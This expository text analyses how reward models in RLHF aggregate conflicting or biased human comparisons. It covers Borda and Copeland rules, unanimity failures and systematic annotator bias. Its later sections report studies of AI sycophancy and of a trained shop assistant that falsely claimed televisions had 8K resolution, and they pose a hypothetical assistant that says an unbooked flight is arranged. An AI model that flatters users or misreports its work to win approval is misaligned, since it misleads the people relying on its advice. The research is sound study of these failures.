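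Without such a check, their agreement may have another explanation. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) developed a method for anthropologists to find out what a culture regards as the correct answer to a question. The more people independently give the same answer, the more likely it is to be the culture's. The anthropologist wants to learn about the shared upbringing that makes them agree. For an evaluator who wants to know what is good for Mira, that upbringing is a possible source of shared error. If nine of her fellow residents in a care home all think she should stop fasting, their agreement is good evidence of what people like them believe, but much weaker evidence that fasting is bad for her.

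Mulligan is more optimistic about finding a common question. He imagines a city divided over whether to spend money on a library or a ballet company, where an alderman suggests choosing whichever will make the city happier. If the residents accept this aim, one of the options is right, even though neither taste is better than the other. Mulligan argues that an aim as general as justice can be enough. Similarly, Mira, her doctor and her sister might all accept that they are trying to find out what is good for Mira. They would then share a question, but the jury theorem also requires each of them to be more likely than not to answer it correctly, and agreeing on the question is no evidence of that.

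The doctor and Mira might not even be answering the same question. The doctor might be saying which drug will keep Mira alive longest, while Mira is saying which life she would rather have. Both could be right, and counting their votes together would make no sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in politics, too, the difficulty is often that nobody has clearly defined the decision.

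An evaluator can reduce this problem by asking separate questions and relying on different judges for each. If the evaluator takes the years of life on each drug from the doctor and the value of q from Mira, A comes out slightly ahead, although two of the three judges voted for B. This treats Mira as the expert on q. If q has no right answer, the evaluator can't justify using her value on grounds of accuracy, and has to justify it on the grounds that it is her life.

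People can also vote on what is good for themselves. Suppose a clinic can stock only one drug for 1,000 patients, of whom 600 would do better on A and 400 on B. If each patient has an 80 per cent chance of correctly identifying which drug is better for her, the expected vote for A is 600 × 0.8 + 400 × 0.2 = 560, and A will almost certainly win. The majority will then have chosen the drug that is better for most patients, although each patient judged only which was better for her. But if the patients who do better on A would gain 1 each from getting it, and those who do better on B would gain 3 each, choosing A produces a total gain of 600, while B would have produced 1,200.

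## What a reward model does with conflicting comparisons

Developers who train a language model on people's comparisons have a problem like the clinic's. They must turn many people's choices into one ranking of answers, but the choices don't show how much each person would gain. Their usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version.

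1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. An annotator picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices from many annotators.
3. The developers train a reward model to give each answer a score, so that the scores predict the annotators' choices.
4. They train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

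The reward model receives the answers but usually no information about who compared them, so annotators who disagree all influence the same score.

### Turning choices into scores

The third step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that an annotator chooses answer a over answer b with probability

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))),

where r is the score. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. If a scores one point more than b, it is 73 per cent, and if a scores two points more, it is 88 per cent.

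The likelihood of a set of scores is the probability they give to all the choices that the annotators made. Developers look for the scores with the highest likelihood, which is the same as minimizing the loss

L = the sum over all choices of log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen))).

Suppose 60 of 100 annotators choose A over B. If the two answers have the same score, the average loss per choice is 0.693. If A scores two points more, the loss rises to 0.927, because that gap makes the 40 choices of B improbable. The loss is lowest, at 0.673, when A scores log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 points more, and the model then correctly predicts that 60 per cent choose A.

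The same gap between the rewards for A and B can fit two different groups. Every annotator might find the choice difficult and pick A 60 per cent of the time, or 60 out of 100 annotators might always pick A and the other 40 always pick B. The Bradley–Terry model describes the first group. Halpern and colleagues point out that when annotators really disagree, developers who fit such a model are combining preferences, even if they think they are estimating a quality that everyone perceives.

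In the fourth step, the best possible language model would give each answer y with a probability proportional to

(original probability of y) × e^(β r(y)),

where a larger β means a weaker penalty for drifting. Suppose the original model gives A and B equally often. With β = 1, the gap of 0.405 leads the new model to give A 60 per cent of the time, which matches the annotators. With β = 10, it gives A 98 per cent of the time, and the 40 per cent who prefer B hardly ever see it.

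Developers can train some skills without human comparisons. They can often use a program to check a calculation or a piece of code, and reward correct answers directly. For other questions, a language model can make the comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, report that the AI company Anthropic first asked annotators to judge answers by principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness. It later wrote a longer set of principles, called a constitution, to guide the comparisons. Still, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, describe human preference data as the main way to align language models with human values.

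A constitution also leaves much of the problem of disagreement unsolved. Someone has to combine people's views about which principles to include, and the principles can conflict. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter that ranks the answers, so the results below apply to principles as well as annotators.

### How pooled comparisons become a Borda count

Suppose a patient asks a model about the side effects of her medicine. Answer A lists every known effect, B gives the main ones, and C is a vague reassurance. Sixty per cent of annotators rank A first, B second and C third. The other 40 per cent rank B first, C second and A third, because the full list alarms them so much that they consider it worse than the vague answer.

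A majority puts A first, but B wins the Borda count, with an average of 1.4 points to A's 1.2 and C's 0.4. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons ranks the answers in the same order as the Borda count. If we set C's score to zero, the best fit gives B 1.55 and A 1.24.

| Comparison | Annotators who choose the first answer | Share that the fitted scores predict |
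|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted scores predict the wrong win rate for every pair, and for A and B they also predict the wrong majority. But they get each answer's average win rate right, which in both columns is 60 per cent for A, 70 per cent for B and 20 per cent for C.

The proof starts at the minimum of the loss, where a small change to any one score has almost no effect on the loss. For the Bradley–Terry loss, this means that each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted win rate, so answers that win more often must have higher scores. The model therefore ranks answers by how often they win, which is the Borda count.

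The theorem assumes an ideal case in which developers choose pairs of answers at random and have enough data to know what share of annotators prefers each answer in every pair. It also assumes that the reward model can give each answer any score, regardless of the other answers' scores. Some sets of comparisons, such as those in which one answer always wins, would push a score to infinity, so Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty for large scores.

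In the example, nobody ranks C first, yet including it changes whether A or B scores higher. If annotators compared only A and B, A would score 0.405 higher than B. Halpern and colleagues give a version of the theorem in which some answers appear more often than others, and an answer's win rate is an average weighted by how often it is compared with each opponent. With the same annotators, B scores higher than A whenever C makes up more than a fifth of the answers in the comparisons. The ranking of A and B therefore depends on how often the language model wrote something like C.

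Paraphrases make this worse because ten versions of the vague answer count as ten opponents. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates. Developers must decide how similar answers must be to count as near-duplicates, and C would still count once.

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the reward model, and treat the minority's choices as noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat by a majority. A beats both B and C, so the winner changes to A.

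Annotators who understand the Borda count can also exploit it by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 per cent falsely ranked B last, A would keep its 1.2 points and win, since C would have 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 and B would have 0.8.

### When the compromise is worth more

A could be the better choice because a majority prefers it, or B could be better because nobody ranks it last. B has the higher sum of utilities if the 40 per cent who prefer B care more than 1.5 times as much about the choice as the 60 per cent who prefer A.

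The Borda count in effect gives every step in a ranking the same value. The majority ranks B one step below A, and the minority ranks it two steps above, so the minority is treated as caring twice as much and B wins. Participants in Ambuehl and Bernheim's experiment seem to have used rankings similarly, to infer how strongly people felt, but these two sets of utilities show that such inferences can be wrong.

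| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case, the 60% | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| First case, the 40% | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| First case, average | 6 | 9.4 | 2 |
| Second case, the 60% | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Second case, the 40% | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Second case, average | 9.2 | 5.2 | 3.6 |

B is much better in the first case and A is much better in the second, but both cases produce exactly the same comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such data, however many comparisons it uses. They also show that a reward model can get this ranking wrong even when the majority prefers the answer with the higher average utility on every pair. This happens in the second case, where the reward model puts B first.

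Each person's utility for an answer differs from the average for that answer by some amount. If these differences follow the same distribution for every answer, independently of one another, and the distribution has a reasonable shape, the reward model does rank answers by average utility. This condition is plausible if the differences are random slips of attention, but not for the list of side effects, which divides people much more sharply than the summary does.

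The failure can be serious when a minority has much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for students applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for their studies. The assistant then learns from the comparisons to leave out information that a few students badly need.

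Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, analyse a case with the same structure. Suppose 70 per cent of people gain 1 from an answer and the rest lose 10, so the average person loses 2.3. If everyone chooses with Bradley–Terry probabilities, the first group picks the answer 73 per cent of the time and the second almost never does. The answer still wins 0.7 × 0.73 = 51 per cent of its comparisons, so it gets the higher score. If the second group lost 1,000 instead of 10, the figure would still be 51 per cent, because that group already rejects the answer almost every time.

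Aouad and colleagues show that when a reward model scores answers by a weighted sum of their features, the fitted weights can be an average of people's own weights that counts undecided people more. They assume that the feature differences between answers follow a normal distribution. Each person then counts in proportion to the variance of her choices, p(1 − p), averaged over the pairs of answers, where p is the probability that she chooses the first answer in a pair. This variance is 0.25 on a pair where she is undecided and about 0.01 on a pair where she is 99 per cent likely to choose one answer.

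If people are confident because they care a lot or know a lot, this weighting is hard to defend. But giving full weight to strong preferences would risk catering to whoever has the most extreme ones, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn against, and would give annotators a reason to exaggerate.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

All the annotators in the example prefer B to C, and the fitted scores also rank B above C. The Borda count always ranks an answer above another if everyone prefers it, because each annotator gives it at least one more point. But a real reward model also has to score answers that nobody has compared. It calculates scores from features of the answers, using the same parameters for all of them, so it can give an answer a lower score than one that every annotator ranked below it.

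Suppose the reward model can use only the length of an answer, and gives w points per 100 words. A has 200 words, B has 100 and C has 110. With the same annotators as before, the loss is lowest when w is about 0.31, so A scores 0.62, C scores 0.34 and B scores 0.31. The model ranks C above B, although every annotator prefers B to C.

The reversal happens because most annotators prefer A, the longest answer, to each of the others, which favours a positive w. The comparison between B and C favours a negative w, but these answers differ by only ten words, so misranking them adds little to the loss.

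The model's narrowness could explain this, because a score based on length can produce only the rankings A, C, B and B, C, A, and the second overrules the majority twice. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a fitted model can also overrule annotators when each annotator's ranking can be reproduced by some set of weights. The paper considers scores that are weighted sums of features. Any annotator's own weights would respect every unanimous preference, but minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a broad class of convex losses, can produce weights that reverse one.

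In a small example based on the proof, answers have two features, length and accuracy. Sixty per cent of annotators prefer longer answers, but a point of accuracy matters four times as much to them as 100 extra words. The other 40 per cent care only about length and prefer shorter answers.

| Answer | Words | Accuracy | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 300 | 1 | 0.81 |
| E | 200 | 1 | 0.54 |
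| F | 100 | 0 | 0.27 |
| G | 90 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

The majority ranks D, E, F and the minority ranks F, E, D, so each pair splits 60 to 40. Evenly spaced scores fit these comparisons best, and length alone can produce them. The best-fitting model therefore gives 0.27 points per 100 words and none for accuracy, although most annotators care about accuracy and none dislikes it. Everyone prefers G to F because G is shorter and more accurate, but the model gives G the lower score.

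G was not among the comparisons that determined these weights, and including it need not help. Ge and colleagues add a near-copy of each of the three answers. This mostly repeats the original comparisons, so the best weights hardly change. If F and its copy are similar enough, ranking those two wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss. (Nasipuri and colleagues note that the published proof contains one wrong value, and that the result survives its correction.)

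Hollender and Kraiczy show that four answers are enough, and compare the total size of the weights to a budget. When annotators disagree, large gaps between scores increase the loss, because someone will have chosen the lower-scoring answer. Minimizing the loss therefore keeps the weights small, and comparisons between very different answers have the most influence on how this budget is divided among the weights.

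Misranking two nearly identical answers matters because the same weights apply to every other answer. In the example, an answer ten words shorter than F and a full point more accurate would also score below F.

In this case, the method violates a second requirement, which Ge and colleagues call pairwise majority consistency. If some available score agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, the method should choose that score's ranking. The majority's own weights give such a score for all four answers, but the fitted weights rank at least one pair against the majority.

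A more flexible model doesn't remove the problem in principle. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or is computed by a network with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. For polynomials of degree k, their construction uses k(k + 1) + 2 carefully placed answers, which is 4 for a weighted sum of features and 112 for degree 10, so a more flexible model fails only on a larger set. The theorems don't show that a large modern network fails on the comparisons developers collect.

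Perfect agreement is also rare among many annotators. Halpern and colleagues think the requirement to respect it still matters, because a method that violates this requirement ignores the strongest possible consensus. Hollender and Kraiczy think it matters most for a handful of principles, which may well all favour the same answer.

### Losses that follow the majority

The Bradley–Terry loss has no upper limit, so a comparison that the scores get badly wrong can have a large effect on the total. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, propose losses that limit this effect, each designed to approximate a different voting rule. One of them approximates the Copeland rule. Another assigns each comparison a loss of

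1 / (1 + e^((r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / τ)),

where τ is a small positive number. This is close to 0 if the scores clearly agree with the annotator and close to 1 if they clearly disagree, so the total is roughly the number of comparisons that the scores get wrong. Minimizing that number is the Kemeny rule, and it is also how Condorcet proposed to find the most likely ranking.

In the side effects example, the ranking A, B, C contradicts the fewest comparisons, so this loss favours A. But training becomes harder. The new loss is almost flat for comparisons that the scores clearly contradict, so those comparisons barely change the scores, and training may settle on scores that are far from the best.

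An and colleagues list the Kemeny rule among those that respect unanimity. This is true if the model can produce any ranking, but Ge and colleagues found that the rule can violate unanimity when scores must be weighted sums of features. They also proved that every rule that uses only the direction of each majority fails under this restriction. Changing the voting rule therefore doesn't by itself fix the failures caused by restricting the model.

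The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues is instead meant to rank answers by average utility, which is the ranking that Harsanyi's theorem supports if everyone has equal weight. It chooses the scores that agree with as many comparisons as possible. The Kemeny rule minimizes the same count of disagreements, but Aouad and colleagues justify the method by assuming that people's utilities are symmetric around the average, so for everyone who likes an answer more than average by some amount, someone else likes it less by that amount. The majority then prefers whichever answer has the higher average utility.

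Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on artificial annotators calibrated to real people, without requiring the annotators' utilities to be symmetric. The standard method's rankings differed from the population's average preferences on 12 per cent of pairs, and the sign estimator's on 8 per cent. This is encouraging, but the sign estimator still fails in the example they use to criticize the standard method, where an answer gives 70 per cent of people a gain of 1 and the other 30 per cent a loss of 10. Utilities there are far from symmetric, and the harmful answer still wins 51 per cent of comparisons, so the sign estimator also ranks it higher.

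The sign estimator also learns slowly. The guaranteed upper bound on its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes eight times as much data. Many statistical methods would need only four times as much.

### Imposing the requirements directly

Ge and colleagues propose a method that builds the ranking from the top. For each position, it goes through the remaining answers, starting with those that beat the most others by a majority. It picks the first one that some set of weights could place there without changing the earlier positions or reversing any unanimous preference. In the case with length and accuracy, this yields the majority's ranking D, E, G, F.

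The method satisfies both requirements, but it requires a lot of computation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as a sequence of linear programs whose number grows with the square of the number of answers, so 1,000 answers could require half a million programs. The method also assumes that the features can reproduce every annotator's ranking. Because it follows majorities, it would give everyone the full list of side effects, even if the minority had far more to lose.

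Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption about rankings. They add a separate correction to each answer's score, and look for the smallest total correction that makes the scores respect every unanimous preference and, where possible, every majority. If majorities form a cycle, they ignore enough of those majorities to break it. In the example where only length counts, suppose each preferred answer must score at least 0.1 more than the other. The solution with the smallest correction gives 0.1 points per 100 words and subtracts 0.11 from C. A then scores 0.2, B 0.1 and C 0.

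A correction to C does not help score an answer that nobody has compared. Without the correction, the score still depends only on length and ranks C above B. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a second method that also penalizes the feature-based part of the score for each comparison it gets wrong. On a real dataset that recorded each annotator's choices, the feature-based part violated the requirements only 16 per cent less often than a Bradley–Terry model with the same features.

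Developers could also keep the loss and change the comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy prove, under some further assumptions, that a Bradley–Terry model with weighted features respects unanimity if the differences between the paired answers are all equally large and point equally often in every direction. No type of comparison can then outweigh the others, as differences in length did for G. Real pairs of answers aren't balanced in this way, so developers would have to select or reweight them. Even with perfect balance, the score may not follow majorities.

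### Conflicts that no score can represent

Some disagreements are impossible for any reward model to fit exactly. Suppose two thirds of annotators prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. To predict these shares, a reward model would have to score X log 2 ≈ 0.69 higher than Y, Y 0.69 higher than Z, and Z 0.69 higher than X, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three the same score.

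Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) note in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a model with fewer features may avoid such a cycle because it represents some of the answers identically. They divide the avoidable loss into a part caused by missing features and a part caused by preferences that no score can fit. Adding features tends to reduce the first and increase the second. In their experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest with a moderate number of features. Adding features can't make the best possible score worse, because a score doesn't have to use them, so the higher loss with more features probably comes from the difficulty of fitting a larger model.

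Nash learning from human feedback does without scores and looks for a language model whose answers annotators would prefer to any other model's at least half the time. In the cycle, that model gives X, Y and Z a third of the time each. If one answer beats every other by a majority, as A does in the side-effects example, the model always gives that answer.

Halpern and colleagues study how much average utility these methods can lose, measured as the ratio of the best possible average utility to what each method achieves in the worst case. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that annotators choose with Bradley–Terry probabilities based on the difference in utility multiplied by η, so a larger η means more decisive annotators. When η is large, the ratio can reach about η for standard training without the penalty for drifting, and perhaps as much as a multiple of η². For Nash learning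 it is at most about η/2, and no method can do better with one comparison from each annotator.

One comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Asking each annotator for more comparisons can get around this limit. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, if people's preferences have a suitable structure, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the different types of people and how common they are. Developers could then maximize average utility, or a rule that gives extra weight to whoever does worst, but they would have to choose between these aims openly instead of accepting the one built into standard training.

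Developers can also keep a record of the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested these models on comparisons from Anthropic. In half of the comparisons, people chose the more helpful answer, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one. The researchers then gave the reward models pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous help. A standard reward model trained on all the comparisons scored the dangerous answer higher for 25 per cent of these prompts.

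The researchers then ranked answers by the low end of one model's predicted range, which penalizes answers that look good by one standard and bad by the other. The figure fell to 13 per cent. The model judged helpfulness on ordinary prompts with 66 per cent accuracy, compared with 68 per cent for the standard model. This approach depends on the comparisons conflicting. If all the annotators overrate an answer for the same reason, the predicted range can be narrow and its low end still too high.

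## Systematic error in human comparisons

A record of disagreement doesn't help developers when annotators agree on a mistake. Suppose a patient asks a model whether she can take two medicines together. One answer is correct and worth 1 to her, and another is wrong and worth 0. The wrong answer sounds more confident, which adds 1.5 to the value that every annotator sees in it. Annotators therefore compare 1.5 with 1, and under the Bradley–Terry model they choose the wrong answer with probability

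1 / (1 + e^(1 − 1.5)) ≈ 0.62.

### Random error and shared bias

If the annotators were only careless, more comparisons would correct the ranking. Suppose careless annotators choose the correct answer 55 per cent of the time, while biased ones choose the wrong answer 62 per cent of the time, as above. Condorcet's theorem implies that as the number of independent comparisons grows, the majority answer becomes more likely to be correct among the careless annotators but more likely to be wrong among the biased ones.

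| Number of comparisons | Chance that a careless majority picks the correct answer | Chance that a biased majority picks the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 63% | 80% |
| 101 | 84% | 99% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | almost 100% |

Testing the reward model on new comparisons won't reveal the problem to developers. The best-fitting scores put the wrong answer 0.5 points ahead, which correctly predicts that 62 per cent of new annotators will also choose it. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training models with human feedback, Lambert calls a reward model's accuracy a proxy for a proxy, because it measures agreement with annotators rather than the quality of the resulting language model.

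Training can also enlarge the error. Suppose the original language model gives both answers equally often, and the penalty for drifting from that model is so weak that training multiplies the gap of 0.5 points by 10. The new model then gives the wrong answer e^(10 × 0.5) ≈ 148 times as often as the correct one, or more than 99 per cent of the time. Lambert warns that optimizing too hard against a reward model amplifies the biases in its data.

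A confident tone does no harm when the answer is correct, and such an answer would score 2.5. But suppose the model can't answer reliably. Its best guess is right 30 per cent of the time, and saying "I don't know" is worth 0.5 because the patient will then ask a pharmacist. The guess is worth 0.3 on average, but annotators will value it at 1.8 if it sounds confident, so training rewards confident guessing.

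### Why choices don't reveal the error

We called the annotators' response to tone a bias, but they might simply like confident answers, and we can't tell which from their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this ambiguity is general. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

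Suppose one person always takes the action with the highest reward. Another has the same reward function with every sign reversed, and always takes the action with the lowest reward under it. Only the first gets what she wants, but the two behave identically in every situation, so further observation cannot tell them apart. A third person might want nothing and act the same way by reflex.

The annotators' choices have equivalent explanations.

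| Value of being correct | Value of a confident tone | How annotators choose | Share who choose the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | They mistakenly add 1.5 for tone | 62% |
| 1 | 1.5 | They tend to choose what they value more | 62% |
| −1 | −1.5 | They tend to choose what they value less | 62% |

The last explanation seems absurd, and scientists usually dismiss absurd explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given reward function and planner. Reversing both adds little more than two minus signs to the program. The theory that a person always does exactly what she wants is shorter than any realistic one, because it needs no list of biases. A realistic theory would have to include, for example, how much an irrelevant number sways what people will pay, and why it sways them more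 for chocolate than for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the result about reversed signs, assuming a reasonable programming language. They argue only informally that every realistic theory is much longer than the absurd ones, though their examples make this plausible. They also draw on an earlier theorem to show that if an assistant assumes nothing about people's rationality, then whatever it does, some reward function consistent with their behaviour makes its loss at least half the largest possible.

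People judge one another's aims all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. In one of their examples, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want to win money and think her cards are better than Bob's. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and judge from his manner that his cards are better. Knowing how she reasoned would tell us which is true, but only if we could interpret her reasoning correctly.

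Asking her also requires assuming that people usually report their aims sincerely. This assumption is modest, and an evaluator who rejects it will learn very little about anyone. Mira's doctor relies on the same assumption in treating her answer about liver damage as evidence of a false belief.

### Assumptions that help and assumptions that mislead

If developers assume that annotators want correct answers and that a confident tone has the same effect on every question, they could measure that effect with pairs of answers that differ only in tone. If annotators choose the confident version 82 per cent of the time, tone adds 1.5 to an answer's score. Subtracting 1.5 from the score of the wrong answer about the medicines leaves it at 0, below the correct answer's 1, which is the true ranking.

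The same correction fails if the effect of tone varies between questions. Suppose annotators know the subject of the next question well, so a confident tone adds only 0.2 to an answer's apparent value. The confident answer is worth 1 and the plain one 0.5. Annotators therefore compare 1.2 with 0.5, and 67 per cent of them choose the confident answer, which is better. If developers still subtract 1.5 for tone, the better answer scores −0.3 and ranks below the plain one. More comparisons would make developers surer of this false ranking, as they did when nobody corrected for tone.

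The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that people choose the better option more often than the worse one. Armstrong and Mindermann note that this kind of assumption fails when someone repeats the same mistake. If Mira skips her evening pill on 30 Mondays, the model implies that she doesn't think it worth taking. Assuming instead that she gives future effects half the weight of present ones can explain why she plans on Sunday to take Monday's pill and then skips it. Owain Evans and colleagues have estimated biases of this kind together with people's preferences.

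But an observer who sees only the skipped pills might make that assumption about a patient who has stopped because the pill doesn't work, and then urge her to take it. A general assumption about error therefore needs support from other evidence, such as what the patient planned and what she believes about the pill.

### The inversion problem

Designers of other systems that learn from behaviour face the same difficulty, which *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2023) calls an inversion problem. The designer wants to know a mental state, such as a preference or an expert's considered opinion, but has data only on behaviour and must infer the mental state from it.

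They compare this to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long a sound takes to return, and the crew need physics to turn that time into a distance. If sound travels at 1,500 metres a second and an echo returns after two seconds, the object is 1,500 metres away. A crew who assumed a speed of 1,600 metres a second would calculate 1,600 metres, and more echoes would not correct the error. Similarly, inferring people's preferences from their behaviour requires psychology to explain how the two are related.

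Kleinberg and Mullainathan imagine a "smart" pantry that learns what its owner eats and reorders it. The owner has limited himself to small bags of crisps because he can't stop eating them once they are in front of him. Because he finishes every bag, the pantry orders larger ones. Its predictions of what he will eat become more accurate, but its orders become worse for him.

They also describe an audit of Facebook in the United States and India. Facebook's feed ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. The audit found that the feed ranked posts by friends of another race or religion lower, even after allowing for how interested the user was in the content. Users said they valued both groups' posts about equally. Those answers alone would be weak evidence, because people may say what sounds fair. But Facebook's suggestions of new friends, which people consider more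 deliberately, didn't show the same pattern, and time pressure seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory version of the task. These findings suggest that hurried clicks were part of the cause.

Experts' judgments can contain systematic errors too. Developers often use radiologists' diagnoses to train programs that read X-rays, because they rarely have a better record of what was wrong with the patient. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite research suggesting that radiologists may make up to 25 per cent more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A program that predicts their diagnoses perfectly will reproduce those errors, and its designers usually don't record how long each radiologist had been working.

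*Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from human preferences, applies the idea to annotators, who may be tired, influenced by the previous example, or answering strategically. It suggests giving more weight to consistent annotators, modelling their fatigue, and asking how confident they are. These steps should reduce random error but would do little about the confident tone, because annotators who are always misled by it are consistent and may feel sure of their judgments.

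Kleinberg and Mullainathan define a preference as what someone would choose more deliberately and consciously, and they accept that nobody can measure true preferences. Their definition is one of the assumptions that can't be inferred from behaviour, much like Ferreira's decision to defer to choices that people confirm. It suits the crisps example, since the owner set the limit himself. It is less clearly right when deliberation leads someone to forgo a pleasure she would have been glad of.

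### What people reward when they ask for advice

Annotators may favour answers that flatter the user as well as answers that sound confident. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with or flatters users too much, and were studying this behaviour in language models by 2022. Recent experiments have tested how it affects users.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The top comment on every post said the writer was in the wrong. Eleven language models available in 2025 sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time on average. Some of the forum's verdicts may be wrong, but it is unlikely that about half of them are.

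In one experiment, 804 participants each imagined having written one such post, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of the writer's behaviour. In a second experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a model instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. Participants then answered questions on numerical scales. The table shows how much higher or lower the average answers were after approval than after disapproval.

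| Participants' answers | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right they thought they were | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the reply or model | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the model again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

The version published in *Science* in 2026 reports three experiments with 2,405 participants and finds that a single interaction makes people less willing to take responsibility. It also reports that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did.

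In the second experiment, both versions of the model had instructions to take a side, so the difference between them combines the effects of approval and disapproval. The experiment did not measure how people would rate balanced advice. Some participants may have been right about their own conflicts, in which case the approving model gave them the better answer. The imagined disputes are stronger evidence of a mistake, because there the approving reply contradicted the forum's verdict.

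Cheng and colleagues' participants weren't annotators. They were judging advice about themselves, or about someone they imagined being, and a stranger comparing the same two replies might be harder to flatter. But developers also collect comparisons from users. Lambert gives an example in which ChatGPT shows a user two answers to choose between. If developers train on such ratings, they will also be training on users' preference for approval. Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model on their participants' ratings, so their results show an incentive for flattery but don't measure its effect on a model.

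Warmth and approval seem to be separable. In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the reply sounded like a close friend or a machine, and the friendly style didn't change how right participants thought they were. People who ask for advice may also want comfort, but a model could provide it without flattering them or telling them that they have nothing to apologize for.

### Training on satisfied customers

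In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models on ratings that customers would give before finding out whether the advice was good. In their main task, a language model acts as a shop assistant. It can see a table of three products and their features, but the customer can't and has to ask. The customer has one requirement, such as that a television have 8K resolution, and decides whether to buy. During training, another language model played the customers and chose which of two conversations was more satisfactory.

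The researchers measured the actual value of the advice by scoring what each customer bought. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable product costs $400 scores 0.8.

During training, satisfaction rose while the value of the advice fell below zero. In one example, the trained assistant claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. Similar gaps between satisfaction and value appeared when models recommended restaurants and courses.

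Liang and colleagues then tested two trained assistants on 200 people, half of whom used the one trained on immediate satisfaction. Just after deciding what to buy, these users gave it an average rating of 3.74 out of 5. After the buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the average rating fell to 2.65. The advice was worth −0.16 on average, so these users would have done better on average to buy nothing. Their immediate satisfaction did not correlate significantly with the value of the advice.

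The shop example combines persuasion with missing information, because a customer can't catch a lie about a feature she can't see. Liang and colleagues cite theoretical work from 2024 by Leon Lang and others, which suggests that people who can't fully observe what an assistant does may teach it to deceive them. Suppose two assistants both fail to book a flight, and one reports the failure while the other says everything is arranged. A user who rates them straight away will prefer the second assistant. Her mistake comes from missing information rather than carelessness or vanity, and she would rank them correctly if she could see that neither had booked the flight.

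A language model supplied the training comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly real customers would have taught the assistant to lie. The test with 200 people does show that real customers can't tell at first which assistant is better. The other assistant gave much better advice but received an almost identical immediate rating of 3.69.

### Correcting for a known bias

Explicit models of bias have worked when researchers could measure the bias separately. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of search engines. People click on results near the top of the page partly because they look there first, so clicks overstate how useful those results are. Researchers used eye-tracking to measure where people looked, and engineers improved their rankings by correcting for this bias.

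Suppose that out of 100 users, 90 look at the first result and 45 click on it, while 30 look at the third and 24 click on it. Among those who look at each result, 50 per cent click on the first and 80 per cent on the third, so the third is probably better. This calculation requires eye-tracking data, because the clicks alone are consistent with the first result being nearly twice as good.

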